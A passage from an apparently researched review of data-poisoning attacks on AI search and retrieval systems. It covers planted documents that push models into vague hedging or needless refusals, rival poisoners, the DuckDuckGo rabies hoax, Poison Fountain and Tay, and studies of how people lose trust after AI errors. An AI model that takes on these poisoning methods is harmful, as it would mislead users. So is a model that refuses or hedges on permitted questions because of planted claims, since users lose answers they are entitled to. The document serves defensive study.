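The documents work by creating doubt, for instance by claiming that sources conflict or that the matter is too complicated for a definite answer. Models learn in training to hedge when they are uncertain, and these claims trigger that behavior.

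Zhang and colleagues took 100 questions each from Natural Questions, HotpotQA and FiQA, a set of finance questions, and kept those that the clean system answered with a score of at least 4. In their main tests on two Llama-2 models and Mistral-7B, one planted document caused a soft failure in 80% to 98% of cases and an open refusal in less than 15%. During the attack, they let the system fetch six documents instead of the usual five so that the planted document wouldn't replace a sound one. The answers became vague even though the model still had all the evidence it had used before.

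Results on newer small models ranged from 41% to 100%. Documents developed on open models also caused soft failures in 45% to 73% of cases on the commercial models GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini-2.5 Flash and Claude-3.5 Haiku.

To check the language model's scores against human judgment, four graduate students rated 50 answers from each collection. Their estimates of the soft failure rate were within 2.5 percentage points of the automatic ones. The measured rate depended somewhat on which language model judged the answers. On Natural Questions, it was between 81% and 91% across four judges.

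Some soft failures still contain the right answer. In one example, the correct place name, Bass Lake, appeared among invented alternatives, and the response scored 2.8, compared with 5 for the clean response. A patient user might have picked out the right name or checked it. Zhang and colleagues expect most users to blame gaps in the documents rather than an attacker, so the operator could take a long time to find the cause. That seems plausible, but none of the blocking studies measured how users reacted or whether they stopped using the system.

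### When sources disagree

Documents can also disagree without an attacker, because two people may share a name, a web page may be out of date, or an author may be wrong. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) introduces RAMDocs, a test in which some questions have more than one valid answer and some documents contain misinformation. A good system should give all the valid answers and leave out the false ones.

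Models do poorly when retrieved documents conflict. In the paper's method, copies of a model each read one document and debate the answer, then another copy combines their conclusions. Tested with three models, this method scored 26 to 34 out of 100 on RAMDocs and 39 to 58 on FaithEval, where documents conflict but only one answer is right. On FaithEval, it beat the usual approach of giving one model all the documents at once by 16 to 19 points, so much of the difficulty lies in how a system handles the conflict.

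This example shows how much a system's handling of conflicting passages matters. Suppose someone asks when a museum closes on Sundays, and the system retrieves five passages. Three are accurate, date from the past few years, and give 5 p.m. An attacker planted the other two, which are dated this week and give 3 p.m. The table shows what happens under three simple rules, and its last two columns show how many of the five passages an attacker would have to replace to cause a wrong answer or a refusal.

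| Rule | Result in the example | Planted passages needed for a wrong answer | Planted passages needed for a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 5 p.m. (right) | 3 that agree | 3 that don't all agree |
| Answer only if sources agree | Refusal | 5 | 1 |
| Newest source wins | 3 p.m. (wrong) | 1 | Can't happen if every passage gives a time |

Under the rule "answer only if sources agree", the system gives fewer wrong answers but refuses more often. An attacker now has to control all five passages to steer the answer, but only one to block it. Under "newest source wins", the system always answers, but anyone who can publish a page with a recent date can choose the answer.

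Majority vote does best here, but only because the sound passages outnumber the planted ones. Three planted passages would be enough to cause a wrong answer if they all agree, or a refusal if they don't.

A system that answers only when its retrieved passages agree will refuse some questions even without an attacker. If each unpoisoned passage independently has a 5% chance of containing a mistake, all five are correct only 77% of the time ($0.95^5\approx0.77$). The system would refuse nearly a quarter of questions with five passages and about 40% with ten, so retrieving more evidence would make it less helpful.

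Language models don't follow any of these rules exactly. The invented court order, for instance, doesn't dispute the name the user wants, so a vote would count it as an abstention and the other four passages would win. But if a model treats the order as a reason not to answer, that one passage blocks the answer, much as a single passage can under the rule that requires agreement.

### Several poisoners at once

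More than one attacker may target the same question. Chen and colleagues mention elections and product comparisons, where rival groups want different answers. They simulated this with two to seven attackers per question, each promoting a different false answer. The attackers swapped answers until each had tried every one, so that none had the advantage of a false answer that was easier to promote.

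Most attacks did much worse in competition. The table shows how often four of the seven produced the attacker's answer, as a percentage:

| Attack | Alone | In competition |
|---|---|---|
| GASLITE | 87 | 58 |
| PoisonedRAG, knowing the search model | 84 | 12 |
| PoisonedRAG, not knowing it | 74 | 8 |
| CorpusPoison | 41 | 6 |

The main reason was that the fetched set had a limited number of places. One score measures how well an attacker's documents do in the search, with a maximum of 1. It fell from 0.98 to 0.18 for the better-informed version of PoisonedRAG and stayed close to 1 for GASLITE.

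Chen and colleagues also gave each attack a strength $\theta$, chosen so that the probability of attack $i$ beating attack $j$ is

$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i}+e^{\theta_j}}$$

GASLITE had a strength of 1.69 and the better-informed version of PoisonedRAG had 0.11, so GASLITE should win about 83% of their contests. An attack's success when used alone was a poor predictor of how it did against other attacks. CorpusPoison, for example, did better than both versions of PoisonedRAG in direct contests, although it was much weaker on its own.

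Success also depended on timing. ContentPoison, one of the weaker attacks, succeeded 36% of the time alone and 10% of the time when it competed with CorpusPoison simultaneously. It never succeeded when it went first, but it succeeded 40% of the time when it went second and the attacker could see the CorpusPoison documents.

Trust in the system depends partly on what happens when no attacker succeeds. The rival falsehoods might cancel out and leave the true answer, or the model might decline to answer. The study can't show which happens, because none of its five measures counts refusals or correct answers. In the museum example, three attackers who each planted a different closing time would leave only two sound passages, so a majority vote would produce no answer, even though each attacker wanted to steer the system rather than block it.

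### Whether caution itself is a weakness

Shafran and colleagues found that the models with better safety scores were easier to block. Llama-2-7B had the highest overall score on DecodingTrust, a set of trustworthiness tests, and was also the easiest to block. But the comparison covered just three models, and one model's safety score came from a different version of it. Other safety tests ranked the models differently.

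Li and colleagues provide stronger evidence from the internal activity of five open models. Earlier research had shown that a model's internal activity shifts in a characteristic direction when it is about to refuse. The invented records produced this shift in all five models, and in many cases the activity was closer to that produced by a harmful request than by a harmless one. The models were apparently treating innocent questions as dangerous, so these refusals weren't just a reaction to missing information.

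A model's caution does not fully explain how easy it is to block. Of the nine models that Li and colleagues tested, GPT-5.2 was the hardest to block with a dangerous request on all three collections, but the easiest to block with invented risks on two of them. Training had taught it to ignore commands in documents but not to doubt their claims. A developer can therefore remove one way of exploiting caution without making the model less cautious in general. To measure the effect of caution itself, researchers would have to train versions of the same model that differ only in how readily they refuse.

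A defender might reply that refusing is sometimes right. If a court really had forbidden disclosing a name, the model ought to withhold it, and it can't tell a real order from a good forgery by reading the text. When evidence conflicts, the best response depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose the most likely answer is correct with probability $p$, a wrong answer costs $C$ and a refusal costs $R$. The system should refuse when

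$$(1-p)\,C>R$$

With $p=0.6$, the system should refuse to give a drug dose if a wrong answer is ten times as bad as a refusal, because the expected harm of answering is $0.4\times10=4$, compared with 1 for refusing. A wrong answer about the museum's closing time might be only twice as bad as a refusal, which lowers the expected harm of answering to $0.4\times2=0.8$, so the system should answer.

The blocking studies don't make this distinction. They count every new refusal as a success for the attacker, and in Shafran and colleagues' tests that includes refusals that replaced a wrong answer. Their results therefore show how often an attacker can cause a refusal, but not how often the refusal leaves the user worse off.

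The reply doesn't make the attack harmless, though. The attacker lowers $p$ by planting false evidence, so even a system that weighs the consequences perfectly will refuse more often. Those refusals are correct given the documents the system has, but they are still what the attacker wanted.

A system can often avoid the choice by reporting the conflict. It could say that three older pages give 5 p.m. and two pages from this week give 3 p.m., and suggest calling the museum. This is more useful than refusing to answer and more honest than picking a time. But it might count as a soft failure, since the rubric penalises answers that don't commit to a fact. A researcher who used the score to train models would need to separate honest reports of a conflict from empty hedging.

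### Laboratory collections and live search

These experiments use realistic material, since the collections are large and contain real documents, and MS MARCO's come from a real search engine. But the setup favours the attacker. The collections don't change during an experiment, and the search ranks documents mainly by how well their text matches the question, whereas a public search engine can also consider a site's reputation and remove spam. The attacker also usually knows the exact question. This is realistic for a company that puts the same standard questions to its own files, but much less so for a public chatbot.

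Li and colleagues' planted documents reached the top five search results for 71% of questions on MS MARCO, compared with 82% on Natural Questions and 100% on HotpotQA. MS MARCO is larger and more varied than the other two collections, which both come from Wikipedia, so the rate might fall further on the open web. But the questions differ as well, and three collections are too few to establish a trend.

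A more sophisticated search isn't necessarily safer. Li and colleagues added keyword matching and a second model that re-ranks the results, both common in commercial systems. On Natural Questions, some of these combinations fetched the planted document 98% of the time and raised refusals to nearly 90%. The extra steps score documents by relevance, and the attacker had written the planted document to be relevant.

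Artificial test data can also make a defence look better than it is. *X-MADAM-RAG* (2026) adapts RAMDocs to conflicts between Chinese and English documents. The paper's method beat ordinary prompting on the original test, but the documents followed such regular patterns that a program using only fixed rules got a perfect score. When the researchers removed those patterns, the method did worse than ordinary prompting. They leave tests with natural retrieval to future work.

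Trust depends more on how many questions an attacker can affect than on the success rate for each one. Shafran and colleagues made documents that each affected one question, and they list making a document that blocks a whole class of questions as an open problem. Zhang and colleagues report that a single document of theirs often affected three to five related questions.

Suppose a service's 1,000 most common questions make up 2% of its requests, and an attacker blocks answers to 60% of those requests. The attack would make only 1.2% of all requests fail, but someone who asked 100 questions would probably get at least one such refusal if the failures were independent. Whether they noticed would depend partly on how often the system refused without the attack. A few more refusals would be hard to notice on a system like the clean HotpotQA one, which failed on 43% of questions.

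## Cases in deployed systems

Real cases provide far fewer measurements than experiments because nobody fixes the questions in advance or keeps a clean copy of the system for comparison. But they show how companies react when poisoned data reaches a product in use. In the best-documented case, from June 2026, an AI feature of the search engine DuckDuckGo produced the answer that Donald Trump had died of rabies.

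### The rabies hoax

The story came from r/poisonai, a Reddit group created in January 2026. Its members post absurd claims as if they were true, hoping AI systems will pick them up. According to Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies*, the purpose is to show how readily AI presents falsehoods as fact. By June the group had about 45,000 members. They had claimed that the video game Grand Theft Auto VI was sold out until 2030 and that blue whales are orange, but their favourite story was that the US vice president, JD Vance, had died of rabies. Dozens of posts mourned him, someone forged a tribute from Trump, and commenters played along.

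Gray (2026), in *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems*, reproduces a later version in which Trump also dies, on June 7, after letting Vance bite him. In the post, the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had promised Trump that the bite would give him superpowers, citing an article Kennedy wrote in crayon at the age of 14. The post gives Vance's age at death as 205.

Few people would take that for news, but WKNA49, a website made to look like a local broadcaster in West Virginia, published a much more sober version. Tom's Guide quotes a passage that attributes the advice to "sources familiar with the situation" and calls the crayon article "literature Kennedy produced during his youth". Hughes (2026), in *Pranksters Successfully Trick DuckDuckGo’s AI Into Telling People Trump Died of Rabies*, writes that the site appears to run largely on AI. If so, software may have made the hoax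 presentable without anyone at the site intending to help the campaign.

DuckDuckGo's Search Assist writes short answers to search queries. Asked when Trump died of rabies, it gave the date as June 7, 2026, and recounted the events with Vance and Kennedy. It cited the WKNA49 article and an ABC News report, which was about an Ohio man who had died of rabies and didn't mention Trump. *Вэнс укусил Трампа и заразил его бешенством* ("Vance bit Trump and gave him rabies") (Antipov, 2026) reports that the search engine Brave also repeated the story of Vance's death.

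According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644*, DuckDuckGo said Search Assist had been "deliberately tricked", fixed the result and planned updates. Brave's spokesperson said that no search engine, with or without AI, is an oracle of truth, and that users should check the sources.

*DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI* (Dellinger, 2026) covered the false answer on the afternoon of June 25, and less than 34 hours later Antipov reported that DuckDuckGo had corrected it. The answer may have been appearing for up to 18 days before that coverage, since Tom's Guide dates the WKNA49 article to June 7. DuckDuckGo has not published how many people saw the false answer.

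### How the hoax got in

Gray writes that DuckDuckGo's language model "absorbed" the false story of Trump's death, which suggests that the model was trained on it. The OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning*, an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, does not specify whether the story was in the model's training data or its input.

The hoax probably reached Search Assist through retrieval rather than training. According to DuckDuckGo's help pages, Search Assist scans the web, generates a brief answer and links to one or two sources. One of the links here led to the hoax. The timing also makes training unlikely. Dellinger lists the models behind DuckDuckGo's AI tools, all made by other companies, and at least one, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, came out in 2025, before r/poisonai existed. DuckDuckGo couldn't have retrained another company's model in a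 day or two, but it could have removed a page from the material Search Assist reads.

The wording of the question probably helped produce the false answer. Before the hoax, journalists had no reason to write that Trump did not have rabies, so a search for the phrase would mostly find the hoax and unrelated stories about rabies. A search for Trump's engagements that week would have found plenty of evidence that he was alive. The spam filter had the same weakness with rare words. But Gray reports that the false answer also appeared when users asked whether the president was dead. A search on that question should have found plenty of contrary evidence, so the wording can't be the whole explanation.

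Antipov suggests that a system may treat a story as confirmed because several pages repeat it. Software may count dozens of similar comments in an odd forum as agreement, even when a person would see a prank. In some systems, a single comment can be enough to change the output. Ten days before the DuckDuckGo story broke, 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* described a preprint in which 13 words of retrieved text from a site like Reddit could change the output of AI agents.

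The hoax had the effect of steering, since it produced one specific false claim and did not otherwise affect the system, but its purpose was broader. Members of r/poisonai gained nothing if people believed that Trump was dead, and the joke worked only if people recognised the answer as ridiculous. This is one of the few cases where the attackers' stated purpose makes it reasonable to describe the poisoning as aimed at trust, although many members may simply have enjoyed the joke.

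### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain, launched in January 2026, is an attempt to poison AI training data. Its members say on its website that they agree with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton that machine intelligence threatens the human species, and that they "want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems" (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*). An anonymous member told the technology news site The Register that the people behind the project work for major US AI companies.

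The project asks website owners to add hidden links that lead AI companies' data collectors to poisoned material, and promises a practically endless supply of it. According to the anonymous member, the material is computer code with logic errors and other bugs.

Faulty code looks more like ordinary training data than gibberish does, so it may be more likely to survive filtering. But developers can test code automatically, which they can't do with most text. As noted earlier, coding models also seem to cope well with training data in which about 5% of the functions are flawed.

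Going well beyond that would take a large amount of poison. If a developer trains a model on 500 billion tokens of code, the campaign would have to get 25 billion tokens into the training set to add faulty code equal to another 5%. That is 25 million files of 1,000 tokens each. An attacker could teach the model one particular bug with far less, but Poison Fountain's stated aim is general damage.

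A week after the launch, Landymore wrote that it was not yet clear how many sites would take part or whether AI companies could easily filter out the data. By December 2026, no count of participating sites and no measured effect on any model had become public. The organisers can count how often data collectors fetch their files, but they can't see which files a company throws away. To measure the damage, a developer would have to train the same model with and without the poisoned files, and would have little reason to publicise a serious effect.

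A commenter in *Poison Fountain*, a discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News, objected that many recent improvements don't depend on web data, because they come from reinforcement learning and from changes in how finished models run. This is too strong, since reinforcement learning starts from a model that has already learned from web data. For code, though, reinforcement learning often rewards programs that work, so it should tend to correct the kind of mistakes that Poison Fountain is meant to cause.

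### Tay

On March 23, 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot with the persona of a teenager, on Twitter, where it was supposed to learn from the people who talked to it. Hostile users fed it racist and sexist remarks, often by telling it to repeat what they wrote, and Tay was soon posting such remarks publicly. Microsoft took it offline within a day. On March 25, the company's research head, Peter Lee, apologised and blamed a coordinated attack on a vulnerability that Microsoft had overlooked.

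Lee did not describe the vulnerability, so it's unclear how much Tay had learned from its users and how much it had merely echoed. Repeating a sentence on command isn't data poisoning, because the chatbot learns nothing from it.

Microsoft, not the public, gave up on Tay. Users could get Tay to make offensive remarks on many subjects, so correcting a single answer would not have helped, and every further hour online was more embarrassing. DuckDuckGo had only one false story to correct and could do so without switching off the feature. An attacker who wants a product withdrawn may therefore need to cause failures that the operator can't fix one at a time.

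### What changed, and what nobody measured

| Case | What people observed | Change in the model's quality | Change in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| DuckDuckGo, 2026 | False answers about one story, then a correction | No measurement, and the underlying models were probably unaffected | No figures for the period after the answer |
| Poison Fountain, 2026 | A public appeal and a supply of faulty code | No measurement | No figures |
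| Tay, 2016 | Offensive posts, then withdrawal within a day | No published measurement | Use ended because Microsoft withdrew it |

Dellinger mentions a 30% rise in installations of DuckDuckGo's app as people turned away from Google's AI-heavy search. The company had reported that rise in May, a month before the false answer made news, so the figure doesn't show how the news affected DuckDuckGo.

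Later installation figures might not show a loss of trust either. DuckDuckGo also presents itself as a way to avoid AI, and in early June it launched a browser extension that offers search without AI. Search Assist is optional, so someone who stopped trusting it could turn it off and keep using DuckDuckGo. It would be more useful to compare how many people turned the feature off before and after the incident. Dellinger feared that the controversy would also damage trust in DuckDuckGo's ordinary search results, but gave no evidence that it had.

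### The campaigners and their critics

Poison Fountain's supporters argue that regulation has come too late. The anonymous member told The Register that nobody can stop the technology now that it has spread around the world, so "what's left is weapons". In online discussions, some supporters have made the more modest argument that poisoned data will at least make training data more expensive to clean, or push companies to pay for material they now take without asking. Artists who use Nightshade have a similar aim. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes a wider hope that models will become "too frustrating to trust".

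*AI poisoning* (Wilkowski, 2026) discusses an article in The Conversation that presents poisoning as civil disobedience in the tradition of strikes and boycotts. The article compares it to Rosa Parks's refusal to give up her bus seat in segregated Alabama. It describes generative AI as a threat to the creative industries and cites an estimate that nearly 2.5 million jobs are at risk in the United Kingdom alone.

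The comparison to civil disobedience fits some campaigns better than others. Parks acted in public and was arrested for it. Members of r/poisonai post under pseudonyms, but anyone who reads the group can see what they are doing. Poison Fountain depends on hidden links and anonymous organisers, which makes it look more like sabotage. Its members might reply that they would lose their jobs if they gave their names, but civil disobedience gets some of its moral force from people accepting such consequences.

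Wilkowski mainly doubts whether poisoning works as resistance. Protective tools such as Nightshade help only artists who know about and use them, and critics have found ways around them. Attacks on individual applications affect few people and last only until the company updates its safeguards. They don't affect the general quality of AI, which threatens creative workers as it rises. Wilkowski argues that an effective attack would have to make AI useless for everything, or at least for its most critical uses, and regards poisoned training data as one attempt at this.

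None of the cases above comes close to that standard, and an attack that did would hurt a lot of people. A hospital with an AI-written bug in its software would suffer whether or not its staff had any say in how AI companies collect data. For campaigners, a joke about rabies does little harm but also puts little pressure on AI companies, while poison that made AI fail in critical uses would hurt users first. The best defense of harmless hoaxes is that they teach people to be careful before someone tries a dangerous one. Hughes also worries about dangerous hoaxes, writing that the joke will stop being funny when political operatives use the same method.

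The rabies hoax was written to fool software, but it also misled people writing about it. Tom's Guide called WKNA49 "an official news channel" in an article explaining that the story was false, and the OECD entry also says a news channel spread the hoax.

Robbie Fordyce, a media researcher at Monash University, told Gray that attacks of this kind are "pretty effective", but that developers accept some poisoned text from Reddit because they want the rest of what its users write. Fordyce compared poisoning to marketers' attempts to get their brands into AI answers. If that is right, filtering out people who post jokes would still leave text from advertisers, who have more money and write more believably.

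Reddit told Gray that, across the whole site, its improved detection had caught around 25,000 fake posts and comments and reduced users' exposure to spam by 20%. The poisoning group was still on Reddit in August, with 46,000 followers.

The effect of poisoned data that gets past the filters may also fade with further training on clean data. Vasilios Mavroudis, one of the researchers behind the 250-document experiment, told Fortune (2025) that there is preliminary evidence of this.

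### The hoaxes nobody hears about

Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page that ranked technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs, with the journalist in first place. Less than 24 hours later, Google's Gemini and other leading chatbots repeated the ranking. Wilkowski describes another hoax, about a cat called Sir Mewlington Von Pissbreath that, according to Google's AI Overviews, wore a top hat and spoke Cantonese.

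These cases show that a hoax can work, and the hot-dog page shows how fast, but they can't show how often hoaxes succeed. If pranksters try 500 stories and AI systems repeat five, the press reports the five, and someone who reads only those reports might think that AI systems repeat anything. Members of r/poisonai have posted a great many false claims, but only the rabies story made headlines. Even that story often failed. Some of the group's posts complain, in character, that various AI models insist Vance is alive and call his death satire.

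News coverage also misses falsehoods that AI systems repeat without anyone noticing. These could do harm, but they matter less for an attack on trust. The AI Incident Database doesn't correct for either gap, since its entry on DuckDuckGo is based on three press reports.

A fairer picture requires choosing the questions first and counting every answer. The American broadcaster NPR did this in 2026 with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, using false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, reports that popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories and passed them on uncritically less often than search engines did. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. DuckDuckGo's false answer was this kind of summary.

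The test may still make chatbots look safer against new hoaxes than they are. A chatbot can usually find rebuttals to propaganda that has circulated for a while, but not to a story invented last week. The rabies hoax had no rebuttals until the press covered it, and a search for Trump and rabies would now also find articles explaining the joke.

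## How people's reliance on AI changes after they see errors

Poisoning can drive people away from an AI system only if they rely on it less after seeing its errors. Nelson and colleagues assumed that spam filter users would do this, but did not test that assumption. Psychologists have studied the response directly, mostly by letting people watch an algorithm make ordinary mistakes.

### Trust, reliance and use

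Stated trust is how much people say they trust a system, and researchers measure it with rating scales and survey questions. Reliance means acting on what the system produces. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) measured it by whether people accepted an AI's output or did the task themselves, and other experiments have people stake money. Continued use means coming back to the product, which companies report as weekly or monthly users.

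A programmer may say they distrust a coding assistant yet open it every day and test each line it writes, so their use is high but their reliance is low. If poisoned training data made the assistant worse, they might test its code even more carefully, and the company's user count would stay the same.

### Turning away from the better forecaster

In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey ran five studies with a total of 2,367 people. In the first, participants played business school admissions officers. They read a few facts about past applicants, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted the percentile at which each had ranked in performance among classmates. A statistical model also predicted this from the same facts.

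Some participants began by watching the model make 15 predictions, with the true result shown after each. Others made 15 predictions themselves, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10. The model was not very accurate, but it was the better choice. Among participants who saw both sets of predictions, the model's average error was 23 percentiles, compared with 27 for their own. Choosing the model would have earned people $1.78 on average, and choosing themselves $1.38.

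People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it make more accurate predictions than they did. In two further studies, the task was instead to rank US states by number of airline passengers, and the model's average error was about half the participants'. In another study, people chose between the model's predictions and a stranger's, and many still rejected the model's, so pride in their own judgement can't be the whole reason.

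The table shows how much lower the share choosing the model was, in percentage points, among people who saw both forecasters than among people who hadn't seen the model's results. These figures are upper limits calculated from the published test statistics. The true figures are within a tenth of them if between 30% and 70% of people chose the model overall.

| Study | People in the study | Alternative to the model | Largest possible fall | Same, counting only people who saw the model win |
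|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 361 | Own predictions | 41 | 33 |
| Applicants | 354 | A stranger's predictions | 24 | 17 |
| Airline passengers | 410 | Own predictions | 13 | 10 (could be chance) |
| Airline passengers, repeated | 1,036 | Own predictions | 16 | 12 |

Reliance fell less when the model was far better than the people. This suggests that people are slower to abandon a tool with a large advantage, although the two tasks also had different bonus rules.

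Stated trust in the model also fell. In the first study, people who had seen no results rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 out of 5, while those who had seen only the model's results rated it at 2.49. People who had seen the model's results were about equally confident in the model and the human, but most bet on the human, so a survey of confidence alone would have missed part of the change in their behavior.

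*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people often prefer an algorithm's judgement to a person's, so this aversion isn't simply a general dislike of machines. The paper describes the reaction to visible errors as a separate finding. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021), people who saw outcomes came to trust an accurate AI more over time, but their trust dropped just after they had followed it and done worse than they would have alone.

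Dietvorst and colleagues compared people who had watched an imperfect model with people who had not. Poisoning, by contrast, worsens a tool that people already know.

### A few confident mistakes

Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, came closer to that situation with a betting game. Participants saw 60 questions, each with an AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could look up the answers. For each one, participants judged whether the AI was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement, and then learned whether it was.

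The simulated AI normally answered correctly 70% of the time and showed higher confidence when it was right. For one group, it got questions 11 to 15 wrong while showing confidence of 70% or more, then returned to normal for the remaining 45. This group bet 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in a group that saw no such errors. Comparing each person's bets before and after the errors gave a drop of 1.4 cents.

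The researchers then varied the number of confident errors:

| Confident errors | Average bet up to question 40 (cents) | Average bet after question 40 (cents) | Correct judgements up to question 40 | Correct judgements after question 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6 | 6.8 | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 87% | 88% |
| 3 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 84% | 82% |
| 5 | 5.4 | 5.3 | 86% | 90% |
| 7 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 80% | 86% |
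| 9 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 72% | 84% |

The effect of a single error was too small to rule out chance, and more than five errors did not lower the bets further. After five errors, people eventually judged the AI almost as well as the group that saw none, but they kept betting less.

Participants in this game could bet either that the AI was right or that it was wrong, so a low bet means they felt less able to tell which, not necessarily that they thought it was wrong. That uncertainty is still a good reason to check a tool's answers or stop using it.

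Dhuliawala and colleagues also tested the effect of showing five right answers with low confidence. Bets fell much less than after confident errors, but participants' earnings suffered nearly as much. They earned about 4.2 cents per question afterwards, compared with 4.0 after the confident errors and 5.2 with neither fault. Soft failures in retrieval systems, such as vague answers, may similarly harm users almost as much as bold falsehoods while damaging trust less. However, the game did not include vague paragraphs, which differ from low confidence percentages.

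### How quickly people change their minds

Biswas and colleagues compared people's beliefs about an AI with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. In a simple version, a person's starting belief counts as if they remembered $a$ right answers and $b$ wrong ones. After they see $r$ more right answers and $w$ more wrong ones, the accuracy they should expect is

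$$\frac{a+r}{a+b+r+w}$$

The 240 participants each made 30 decisions, using an AI to check grammar, plan trips and answer questions about pictures. The researchers had written the AI's outputs in advance to fix its accuracy on each task. People revised their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as fast as the rule prescribes.

Suppose two people both think a chatbot is 80% accurate, and both then see five wrong answers in a row. If a newcomer's estimate has the weight of five remembered answers, four of them right, the new errors should lower it to 4/10, or 40%. A regular user who remembers 500 answers, 400 of them right, should lower the estimate only to 400/505, or 79%. If both move only half as far as they should, the newcomer ends up at 60% and the regular user's estimate hardly changes. Participants in most experiments are new to the system they judge.

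The same count helps to show whether players in the betting game were too slow to trust the AI again. A player who tallied the AI's answers would have seen about 7 right out of 10 before the five errors and 7 out of 15, or 47%, just after them. By the end of the game, the tally would have risen to about 64%. Some lasting caution was therefore reasonable, but the players' bets didn't recover at all.

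Slow revision is consistent with the way people abandoned Dietvorst and colleagues' model. It was quite sensible for them to lower their opinion of a model that missed by 23 percentiles, but they were mistaken to switch to a forecaster that missed by more.

### Distrust that spreads

An AI's errors on one subject can lower people's trust in its answers on others. When the AI in the betting game made confident errors only in mathematics or only in trivia, bets fell by 0.94 cents on that kind of question and by 0.53 cents on the other kind.

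Biswas and colleagues found a similar carry-over between tasks. When people rated the AI's accuracy 10 points higher at the end of one task, they started the next task expecting it to be 3 to 4 points more accurate. At that rate, if bad travel plans lowered someone's estimate by 20 points, they would expect the AI's grammar checks to be 6 to 8 points less accurate. Poisoned data about a narrow subject could therefore make people rely less on a general chatbot even for tasks the poison didn't affect.

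Distrust can also spread to other companies' products. *One Bad Apple* (Richardson, Sachin and Schecter, 2024) studied how watching one algorithm perform badly affects people's aversion to unrelated algorithms. According to Biswas and colleagues, it made people less willing to use the unrelated ones. *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found in four experiments that people generalised more broadly from an AI's error than from a comparable human error. This seems to be because people think of AI as inflexible and unable to learn from its mistakes.

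Moral failures have a similar effect. In *The AI Double Standard* (2024), people who saw one AI behave harmfully thought less of AI systems in general, and they generalised less when the offender was human. The paper also describes 13 earlier experiments, with over 3,000 participants, in which people generalised more from an AI's wrong decisions about government welfare than from a person's. But those participants read written scenarios, and a lower opinion of AI after reading a story is weak evidence that people would give up a tool they use every day.

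### Apologies, explanations and confidence

Most experiments on repairing trust have used robots. A review of these experiments, *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), lists an explanation combined with an apology among the most effective responses to an error, and notes that specific explanations work better than generic ones. Robots that corrected their own mistakes without asking permission also regained more trust than robots that waited for approval or did nothing.

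According to *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), apologies, explanations and promises all restore less trust as failures accumulate, and breaking a promise reduces trust more than a simpler response would have. A company therefore risks losing more trust if it promises "this won't happen again" before it has found all the poisoned data. *When Robots Say No* (2025) reports that the evidence on trust repair is mixed and describes a study in which no strategy restored trust to its original level, although the robot's repeated errors may have left too little time for recovery.

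It's unclear whether an operator should blame someone else for an error. *When Robots Say No* cites an experiment in which the explanation that worked best blamed outside factors. DuckDuckGo did this when it said its search tool had been "deliberately tricked". But in the research that *WSM-Aware HRI* reviews, apologies that accepted responsibility worked better than denials, and a denial was sometimes worse than saying nothing. A company could truthfully blame the attacker for the poison and itself for letting it in, but these reviews don't cover that combination.

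Less is known about apologies from language models. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) compared three kinds of apology from a chatbot that had made a mistake: a stock phrase, an expression of empathy and an explanation. People generally preferred the explanation. But the study had no group without an apology, and a preference for one apology over another doesn't show that any of them would make people rely on the chatbot again.

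In the betting game, stating the AI's confidence didn't repair people's trust either. After the five errors, the percentage given with each answer was again a fair guide to whether the AI was right, but bets stayed low for the rest of the game.

### Widespread distrust and growing use

Chatbot use in the US has grown, so errors may drive people away from AI less easily than these experiments suggest. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026. In it, 49% said they used chatbots, up from 33% in August 2024. The share using ChatGPT rose from 34% in early 2025 to 44%.

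Pew used to ask whether people had ever used a chatbot and now asks whether they ever use one. Someone who had tried a chatbot and given up would have counted as a user only in the older survey, so use may have grown more than the figures show.

Opinions of AI were much less favourable. Forty per cent expected AI to harm society over the next 20 years, while 16% expected it to do good. Adults under 30, who are among the heaviest users, were more pessimistic than older adults. Fifty-nine per cent had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, the same share as in August 2024, although chatbot use had grown by about half since then.

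Pew asked about the accuracy of chatbots' answers only among people who don't use them. Of these non-users, 45% (about 23% of all adults) said distrust of the information was a major reason they don't use chatbots, and 60% said they weren't interested. The survey doesn't separate people who left after a bad experience from people who never tried a chatbot. Among users, 58% said chatbots helped keep them informed and 10% said the opposite.

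Worldwide use also grew. CTV News reports that OpenAI had 900 million weekly users in late February 2026, and OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives a figure of 1.2 billion on September 29. These are net totals, so they would be the same if 300 million people had joined and nobody had left, or if 400 million had joined and 100 million had left in disgust.

### Why the laboratory and the market differ

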